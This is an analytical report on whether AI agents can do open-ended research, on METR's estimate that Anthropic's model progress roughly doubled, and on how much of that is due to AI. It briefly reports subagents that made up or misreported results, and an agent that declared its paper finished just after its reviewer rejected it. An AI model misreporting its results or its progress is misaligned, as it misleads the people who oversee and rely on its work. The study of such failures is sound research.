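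This complicates Naam's adjustment. If a researcher leaves out something essential, a good human colleague will often notice and ask, so an agent that continues without asking and fails has shown a real weakness. Excusing every failure on an ambiguous task would be too generous, and it makes more sense to excuse only failures on tasks that nobody could have completed.

### Two unpublished research questions

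*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with much less clear criteria for success than engineering tasks have. Even a messy engineering task usually ends with something that works or doesn't. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the findings. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

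One question was how the personas that language models can adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has shifted from the data the model started with. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits and further credits for experiments. It could use the web, assign work to subagents and ask for AI reviews of its drafts.

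The agents did all the engineering on their own. They searched the literature, rented and debugged machines, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and produced complete papers. People stepped in to repair a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable rewrite. In a survey the researchers ran beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which proved too pessimistic about the engineering.

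The papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the data-shift paper scored 1, both of which mean rejection. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand." Viet Nguyen objected that the agent on the data-shift question had tested a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Both papers also broke the conference's page limit.

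Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the results were weak. The agent on the data-shift question rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never seriously changed direction again, though it had more than 100 hours left. The agent on the personas question had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five.

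The experiment's built-in AI reviewer found many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. One agent declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

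Dishonesty does not explain the shortfall. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own summary of the study, reports that the researchers spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the papers more convincing. In five cases a subagent made up or misreported a result, and the main agent caught the error each time.

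### How much does the failure show?

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But they quote the reviews at length, and the reviewers' complaints about hand-picked data and unsupported conclusions don't depend much on taste.

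A bad harness may also explain the failures. Its bug forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, though the agents failed in much the same way in both. To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the data-shift experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. This agent did clearly better at finding a dataset with real shifts, but again ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new. It also had the opposite budget problem, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the original harness, it made sweeping changes based on a single example.

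Newer models might do better. The study could not test Fable 5 on the research questions because Anthropic had restricted that model's abilities in frontier AI research, and the study came out before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. The comparison with the human authors is also uneven, because they had months and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped agents that didn't use the time they had. That seems right for these two runs, though an agent that managed its time better could have used the extra days.

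A more important uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving a known metric, such as training speed or test error, agents could speed up a laboratory's work without being able to write a good conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development consists of such improvements.

### What is research taste?

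OpenAI's staff say their agents lack "research taste." *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* explains that this means people are still better at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. TechRadar also lists planning experiments among the agents' weaknesses.

The shadow evaluations suggest that coming up with a plausible idea is easier than judging when to abandon it. The agents had reasonable ideas, but they misjudged how much evidence they needed before giving one up and didn't recognise when the whole project needed a new approach. A researcher with taste has to avoid both dropping a good idea after one weak test and spending months on a hopeless one.

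METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest, supports the same conclusion. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original. Two of the most active human contributors said they had spent most of their own time on ideas that didn't work, so much of the skill must lie in deciding which failures to pursue further.

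That makes taste hard to score. Whether an idea succeeds depends partly on luck, so a single result is weak evidence of the researcher's judgment. No one knows what would have happened if the researcher had chosen a different idea.

Expert opinion is faster but unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second run. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that were accepted. The original authors in a shadow evaluation know the question much better than most reviewers, but even there people disagreed about what went wrong. Some of Kirgis's co-authors saw a lack of creativity in the logs, while others saw poor reasoning or an agent that would not revise its first conclusion.

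AI reviewers were better at finding the flaws in the agents' papers than the agents were at fixing them. If the reviewers' judgments are reliable, companies could use them as checkers in reinforcement learning, and the agents' weakness in taste might then shrink quickly. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing their reliability would require showing them strong papers too, without saying which were which.

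Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the study, thinks AI could soon overcome these limits in creativity and judgment, but he still expects people to remain a bottleneck. He thinks AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them the essential work between tasks that is hard to formalise. OpenAI's reports that agents rarely do high-level planning are consistent with this prediction so far, but they are equally consistent with planning being the next thing agents learn to do.

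## Is AI capability improving faster than before?

Public benchmark scores began to rise faster around April 2024 and have kept roughly that pace since. Anthropic's models seem to have started improving faster again after October 2025, at about twice their earlier rate. Most of the evidence for this second speed-up comes from METR, which saw the scores of models that Anthropic had not released. The estimate is uncertain, and some of the apparent speed-up may come from one large jump.

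### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dates the change to April 2024. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which use chain-of-thought, and with AI labs' growing use of reinforcement learning.

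Epoch AI's record for models without reasoning rose from 128.8 points for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 135.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or about 9.5 points a year. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, already had about 142 points in December 2024. The overall record then rose to GPT-6 Astra's 167 in the next 21 months, or about 14 points a year. Progress did not return to the old rate, as it should have if reasoning had only given models a single boost.

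In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested for acceleration more formally on four measures of capability. It fitted several curves to the historical data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit, because a flexible curve can match old data closely just by fitting the noise. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models.

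The public scores show no clear second acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that scores have risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with its earlier estimate of about 15. OpenAI's flagship models gained 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 a year. However, the index could easily miss a modest change over a few months. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, has an error range of 151.5 to 158.4 points, which is about as wide as half a year of progress.

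### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, although Anthropic redacted much of this from the public version.

According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's summary, gives the reasons for doubt: improvements tend to get harder to find, and progress depends on growing computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in something else. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

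The public version centres on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For example, if scores had been rising by 15 points a year before then, a 1.9-fold increase would bring the rate to 28.5 points a year.

- At the old rate, the best model would have 165 points in October 2026.
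- At 1.9 times the old rate, scores rise by 28.5 points a year, so it would have 178.5 points.
- The old rate would not have produced a model with 178.5 points until about September 2027, eleven months later.

At the low end of the interval, 1.5 times the old rate, Anthropic would have made 18 months of progress in a year, compared with almost three years of progress at the high end, 2.8 times the old rate.

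A doubled slope means that capability is improving faster than before, but not necessarily that it is still accelerating. Even a steady rise in points can mean very fast growth in the length of tasks that models can do. As a rule of thumb, the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points, so a gain of 15 points in a year would make it 8 times as long, and a gain of 28.5 points would make it about 50 times as long. This conversion is shaky because the rule comes from the public ECI.

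METR's overall judgment is more cautious than the interval. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. According to uncutnews.ch, team members still disagreed considerably, though most people on the project accepted the estimate of about two.

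### How Anthropic's own estimates changed

Anthropic had been publishing its own estimates since Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic chooses an earlier model as a breakpoint, then fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, and a ratio above 1 means that progress has sped up.

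| Source | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview system card, April 2026 | 1.86 to 4.28 times, depending on the breakpoint |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR, November 2026 | 1.9 times |

The figures for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 come from thezvi. The first range is wide because it depended on one very strong model. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year and then one model lands 6 points above the line. If the breakpoint is two months before that model, the old rate would have added 2.5 points, but the actual gain is 8.5, so progress looks 3.4 times as fast. If the breakpoint is six months before it, the old rate would have added 7.5 points and the actual gain is 13.5, so progress looks only 1.8 times as fast.

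Early readers could therefore draw very different conclusions from Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the middle of the range, about three times the earlier rate of progress. It converted the jump into 2.86 doublings of the 50% time horizon, which would raise it from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours. METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, so its tests neither confirmed nor refuted the 87-hour estimate.

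Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell because Mythos was one data point and might have reflected an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat. The later estimates support his caution about the threefold figure, but they also show that the speed-up persisted as more models arrived.

The figure rose from 1.5 to 1.9 between September and November, but the first figure was a minimum, and new models can change the estimated slope for the whole year. The rise therefore does not show that progress sped up by that much in six weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

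### One jump or a steeper slope?

A one-time jump in scores can look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress for a while. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and a much larger model adds another 6 points halfway through the year. The year's gain is 21 points, 1.4 times the usual rate, even though progress before and after the jump was no faster than usual. The difference becomes clear the following year, when the gain returns to 15 points instead of staying higher.

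There was some early evidence of a jump in capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 soon after announcing Mythos Preview, and calculated that Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above the trend through Opus 4.6, which is within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same trend. The improvements behind Mythos had apparently done little for the Opus models by then.

The pseudonymous *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) presents several versions of METR's graph redrawn by Claude Opus 5.5. In one, which leaves out the smaller Sonnet models and allows for a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards is still 1.63 times the earlier slope. In another, the faster growth starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for a better model to affect later ones, and the ratio of the slopes is 1.69.

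The table applies the ratios to an old rate of 15 points a year to show how many points each reading implies for the next year if its slope holds.

| Reading | Points gained in the next year |
|---|---|
| A jump, then the old slope | 15 |
| A jump, then 1.63 times the old slope | About 24 |
| No jump, and 1.9 times the old slope | 28.5 |

The second and third readings differ by only about four points, which is less than two months of progress at the faster rate. Predictions for the next year therefore depend much less on whether there was a jump than on whether the slope also changed. Both dprkay and METR think the slope changed.

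Another problem is that the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models if both trends continued. Excluding Mythos, dprkay gets a recent slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. A likely explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The Opus models could then improve very quickly until they had learned most of what they could from Mythos, and then slow down. But dprkay considers this only part of the explanation, because Opus 5.5 and one of the unreleased models are already close to the Mythos line.

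His own best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached roughly double only recently. That would fit the order of the later estimates, but there are too few models to tell whether the slope changed once or twice. He also allows that the pattern could be noise that happens to match what people already expected.

### What the unreleased models add

thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. He thinks the internal models rule that reading out, because they continue along the steeper line. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three recent internal models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.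 The data also included one unreleased model from 2022.

These models are the strongest evidence against a single jump because they came months after Mythos Preview. But there are only a few of them, and they are probably not fully independent of the public models. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each share a date on the graph with a public model, so dprkay infers that each pair came from the same pretrained model. If he is right, each pair tells us less about the trend than two separately developed models would.

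Internal models can also bias the comparison if they appear mostly at one end of the graph. Anthropic presumably had unreleased models in 2024 and 2025 too. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers the company's August 2026 report, in which Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, about a month of progress. If Anthropic always had a model 1.5 points ahead of its public ones, but the graph showed such models only for 2026, the last year would appear to gain 1.5 extra points. With an old rate of 15 points a year, that would raise the slope ratio by about 0.1, or half the difference between the Haiku 5.5 card's 1.7 and METR's 1.9. This bias would be too small to explain the acceleration.

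The August report suggested less acceleration than METR's, since it showed no second jump like the one at Mythos. METR compared the public version with a private one and other internal data and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". A lead of 1.5 points is also compatible with rapid progress. It shows how far ahead Anthropic's internal work is at one moment, and if the company releases models soon after training them, the lead can stay small even when internal and released models are both improving quickly.

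### Was Anthropic catching up, or slow to begin with?

Anthropic might have sped up because it had been behind. A company that trails its competitors can copy ideas they have already shown to work and hire people who know their methods. Its scores would then rise faster than the frontier until it caught up.

Catching up could explain the whole speed-up only if Anthropic had started far behind the frontier. If the frontier gained 15 points in the year, and Anthropic gained 28.5 and ended level with it, Anthropic must have started 13.5 points behind, which is almost eleven months of progress at the frontier's rate. A gap that large is hard to reconcile with the late 2025 results, when Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, compared with about three for GPT-5. A smaller gap could still explain part of the acceleration.

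Catching up also can't explain fast growth once a company is in front. Claude Fable 5 was the latest record-holder in Epoch AI's table, which runs to June 2026, and Anthropic trained the three internal models after that. If those models are on the steeper line, Anthropic kept improving at that pace when it had little left to copy. However, the period since June is short, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a strong competitor by September.

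METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger. For example, if the earlier rate were 18 points a year instead of 15, a recent rate of 28.5 would be an acceleration of 1.6 times instead of 1.9.

The choice of starting date matters for the same reason. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as comparing Anthropic's last year with the two years from October 2023. That period begins six months before the speed-up that Epoch found. If scores rose at 8 points a year for those six months and at 15 points a year for the next eighteen, the average would be about 13. The recent rate of 28.5 points a year would then be about 2.2 times the average for the period, but 1.9 times the 15-point rate.

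METR's overall judgment uses a baseline that starts in March 2024, which avoids most of this problem. The old rate also doesn't look especially slow. Anthropic's trend through Opus 4.6 was 13.6 AECI points a year, close to the 14 or 15 ECI points that Epoch found for the best models from all companies. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores, so this is only a rough check. But the old rate would have to be wrong by a factor of almost two to remove the acceleration completely.

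### Do the gains extend beyond tasks that are easy to grade?

The AECI consists mostly of tasks whose answers a program or another model can check. METR therefore limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and, according to uncutnews.ch, is less certain what the acceleration means for broader work. Since reinforcement learning works best on well-specified tasks, a laboratory's models could improve twice as fast on them while improving at the usual rate, or more slowly, at choosing a research direction.

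Benchmarks also measure the strongest models less precisely. Most of those in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score more uncertain. Under the ECI's formula, with the steepness of 0.1 from the earlier example, the difference between scoring 97% and 98% on a benchmark is about 4 ECI points, or more than three months of progress at the old rate. Using many benchmarks averages out some of the errors in individual scores, but this helps less when most of the benchmarks are nearly saturated.

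Success rates on real research tasks would be a better test of broader progress, but OpenAI reported them only for March to October 2026. The rates rose quickly over that period, but they can't show whether progress sped up because there are no comparable rates from 2024 or 2025.

Revenue data go back further and depend on whether customers find the models useful. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing 8 times a year in early 2026. This apparent acceleration may come from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

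For example, suppose one company has revenue of 10 that triples every year, and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40, 190 and then 1,270. It grows 3.6 times in the first year, 4.8 times in the second and 6.7 times in the third, although each company's growth rate stays the same. Revenue also depends on prices and marketing, so it is a weak measure of capability even without this effect.

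METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. It saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and it found that AECI growth had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects, so it is hard to say whether a better measure would raise or lower the estimate. The data best support a doubling on well-specified tasks, but nobody has shown a doubling across intellectual work in general.

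### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine. His statement is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis of its speed and of where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling more dangerous models.

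That last question matters in practice because the policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed it. To decide whether it has crossed such a threshold, a company has to choose a baseline, a breakpoint and which internal models to count, and those choices alone can change the estimate by several tenths.

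Outsiders can check part of the finding if Anthropic keeps releasing its best models. A company that gains 28.5 points a year while the old frontier trend rises by 15 will be almost 7 points above that trend after six months in the lead. That gap is about the size of the margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro, so the public ECI trend should begin to bend upwards within a year. If Anthropic holds its best models back for longer, the public trend could stay straight even if the rate of progress inside the company had doubled.

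## How much of the faster progress is due to AI?

METR tentatively estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, whose models were improving about 1.9 times as fast in October 2026 as a year before. Infobae notes that METR considers the 80% very uncertain. It depends partly on ruling out other causes, some of which are hard to rule out. Anthropic's staff think AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which could be true even if the models are improving only about twice as fast.

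### What 80% of the acceleration means

The 80% applies only to the increase in the rate of progress.

1. If the old rate is 1.0, the new rate is 1.9, and the increase is 0.9.
2. AI causes 80% of that increase, or 0.72.
3. AI alone would therefore have raised the rate to 1.72, or about 1.7 times the old rate.
4. Other causes account for the remaining 0.18, and would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate by themselves.

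If the old rate was 15 index points a year, as in the earlier example, the new rate is 28.5. Anthropic would have gained 15 of those points anyway, AI adds 10.8, and other causes add 2.7. AI's share of all current progress is about 38%, or somewhat more, since researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025. This calculation adds the contributions together, which means that AI alone would make progress 1.72 times as fast as before. If the contributions multiply instead, the figure is 1.67, so the choice hardly matters.

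Uncertainty about the total acceleration matters more. METR would not have been surprised by progress at 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. METR also says, more loosely, that AI is probably causing "a majority" of the acceleration, so the table includes a share of one half.

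| Total acceleration | AI's effect alone, if it causes half | AI's effect alone, if it causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.24 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.32 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 times | 1.72 times |
| 3 times | 2 times | 2.6 times |

### Why METR rules out training compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute matters a great deal, but scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time it grows by the same factor. Suppose a company's score rises by 10 points whenever it triples its training compute. If it does so every year, it gains 10 points a year, even though each tripling costs far more than the last. To gain 20 points a year, it would have to increase its compute ninefold every year.

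Growth in compute can sustain rapid progress, but it explains an acceleration only if the percentage growth rate rises. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI compute grew by over 140% in 2024 and again in 2025, while raw computing capacity more than tripled each year. These national estimates end in 2025, so the internal compute data that METR saw are better evidence about Anthropic.

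An unusually large increase in compute could still partly explain the jump at Claude Mythos Preview, as Todd suggested, but METR's finding makes it unlikely that such an increase explains the faster progress over the whole year.

Compute can also speed up progress indirectly, because researchers need it to test new algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so time horizons grow in proportion to compute. In such a model, the pace of progress at Anthropic could not have doubled unless compute had also started growing much faster. Either compute for experiments started growing faster while compute for training did not, or something outside the model contributed, such as AI doing research. We can't use the model to determine which, because it assumes that algorithms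 can't keep improving themselves without more compute.

### Other inputs and new training methods

A laboratory can also hire more researchers or buy better training data. METR had information on some of these inputs. Its list, which thezvi reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes headcount, the efficiency of algorithms and data, spending on AI agents, and which staff had contributed to which advances. But in its summary, METR expresses confidence only about training compute. In its list of limitations, translated by uncutnews.ch, METR says it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

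In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson lists several competing interpretations of METR's result. Some people think it reflects a single jump or is a side effect of saturated benchmarks. Others suspect that Anthropic has optimised for the measures or shifted more of its training compute to reinforcement learning. Hanson also mentions diminishing returns to money or hardware, presumably meaning that very large increases in spending produced only a doubling. He doesn't estimate how much each explanation contributes.

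The shift to reinforcement learning is probably the most serious rival explanation. It could raise scores quickly on well-specified tasks, which the index mostly measures, while total training compute grew at its usual rate. Epoch AI attributes a similar speed-up in 2024 to reasoning models. AI did little AI research at the time, so a new training method can produce a speed-up of this size without automated research. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still favoured AI as the main cause, but readers can't repeat that comparison.

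OpenAI's experience also suggests caution about crediting AI with the faster progress. In June, its agents began running for more hours than its staff worked, but its flagship models still improved at roughly the usual rate up to GPT-6 Astra, which was released three months later. This is only an early test of whether heavy use of agents speeds up progress. People also supplied the central pretraining ideas for Astra, though some of those ideas may date from before agents were much help.

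### When did AI become the main cause?

METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The timing supports this, since Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025 and Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026. Claude could have contributed as an assistant, but it would be surprising if AI had caused 80% of the acceleration from the start. The Indian Express reports that AI's contribution grew over time.

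It is simpler to suppose that the rate of progress rose during 2026, from about 1.5 to about 2 times the old rate, as in dprkay's guess, than that it stayed at 1.9 times the old rate all year. If it had stayed at 1.9, and other causes supplied half of the increase at first and a fifth by October 2026, their contribution would have shrunk from 0.45 to 0.18 times the old rate. AI's contribution would have had to grow by exactly the same amount, which would be quite a coincidence.

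| | AI adds | Other causes add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, if AI causes half | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 times |
| October 2026, if AI causes 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 times |

In this version, the other causes stay roughly constant and AI's contribution more than triples. The split in the first row is invented, but it shows how METR could be right about both periods.

If AI's share of the acceleration rose steadily from 50% to 80% over the past year, it averaged about 65%, so crediting AI with 80% of everything Anthropic gained above its old trend would overstate AI's contribution.

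### How staff can be 12 times as productive

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its sample size and framing.

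Research might move only about twice as fast even if the polls were accurate about the tasks people had in mind. This would happen if AI made a researcher 12 times as fast at half of the job, such as writing and debugging code, but didn't help with the other half, such as deciding what to test.

- Without AI, a piece of work takes 10 hours, with 5 hours for each half.
- With AI, the first half takes 25 minutes and the second still takes 5 hours.
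- The work now takes 5 hours 25 minutes instead of 10 hours, so the researcher is 1.85 times as fast overall.

If AI speeds up a share s of the job by a factor of g, the general formula is:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / g)

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | 6 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.71 | 1.85 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4 |
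| 90% | 4 | 5.7 | 10 |

If AI speeds up half of a researcher's job, raising that speed-up from 6 times to 12 times makes the researcher only about 8% faster overall. Extending the 12-fold speed-up to three quarters of the job raises the overall speed-up from 1.85 times to 3.2 times. To predict further acceleration, we therefore need to know which tasks AI still can't do, and the polls don't include that information.

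According to the Indian Express, the poll answers were about people's own work, which could mean their whole job. If staff are 12 times as productive at everything they do, the delays must come from elsewhere, such as waiting for machines or for months-long training runs. The formula still applies, but s is then the part of the whole development process that AI speeds up.

The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that more of one kind of work can't make up for less of another. In practice, a researcher can run a dozen quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Economists often use a Cobb-Douglas function, which allows for such substitution. If both halves of the job count equally in it, a 12-fold gain in one half multiplies output by the square root of 12, or about 3.5.

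Jones and Tonetti assume that substitution between tasks is much harder than that. In their model of economic growth, the tasks still performed by slowly improving human labour are "weak links" that limit output even after machines have taken over most of the work. Under this assumption, the overall gain in the example would be between 1.85 and 3.5 times.

Progress may also rise more slowly than research output. If it rose with the square root of output, researchers would need to produce nearly three times as much to speed it up by a factor of 1.7, which is still far below 12 times as much.

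### Faster work and more valuable work

People also use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

For example, an engineer who used to finish one important task a day might now finish three. If the two extra tasks are each worth a quarter as much as the first, the engineer could truthfully report being three times as fast, but the day's work would be worth only 1.5 times as much as before.

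Respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. They made the March 2025 estimate from memory a year later. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group it studied. METR thinks this may be because they had in mind past findings about the gap between how productive people feel with AI and how productive they are.

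### Developers who only thought they were faster

The best-known of those findings comes from METR's randomised trial of early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on mature open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

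Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts had predicted larger savings than the developers did, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

These tools are long out of date, so the trial can't show that current agents slow anyone down. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more relevant today. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting the Anthropic polls by the same factor would reduce the figure of 12 to about 8. That error alone is too small to explain the difference between the polls and a twofold speed-up, though people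 may misjudge their speed by more when they supervise many agents.

METR ran a later study with some of the original developers and some new recruits. The original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. In February, METR (2026) wrote that its central estimate was probably a poor guide to AI's effect on these developers, and decided to redesign the experiment.

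By then it had become hard to find people who would work without AI. One developer from the original study felt torn about taking part again, because "I really like using AI!" Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the others. AI cuts the total from 10 hours to 7.5, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, the trial will show no saving.

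Some developers also failed to finish tasks when METR didn't allow AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the ones that would have taken longest by hand, leaving them out makes working without AI look faster than it is. Developers who used agents often did something else while the agent worked, and then found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR calling its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The earlier finding of a 19% slowdown is therefore a poor argument against METR's later estimate for Anthropic, but we still lack a good controlled trial to support that estimate.

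### Does more code mean more research?

Kwa (2026) started from the amount of code produced, to try to avoid relying on self-reports. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Using several standard economic models, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

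The Cobb-Douglas function again gives a simplified version of the reasoning. If coding is half of research and the amount of code rises eightfold, research output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If coding is only a third, output is multiplied by the cube root of 8, or 2.

Kwa openly assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and this is the weak point. If Claude takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold rise in code is really a fourfold rise in coding output, and research output doubles when coding is half of the work. If half of those changes also contribute nothing, coding output only doubles and research output rises by a factor of about 1.4. The eightfold rise in code can therefore fit a speed-up well above or below the factor of 1.7 that METR's estimate implies.

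Hanson argues that if AI made programmers much more productive, the total wages paid to programmers should have risen noticeably, and they haven't. But that prediction depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. If the price of software halves and customers buy less than twice as much, total spending falls even though each programmer gets more done. National wage totals are also weak evidence about a few thousand people at one laboratory with unusually good access to AI.

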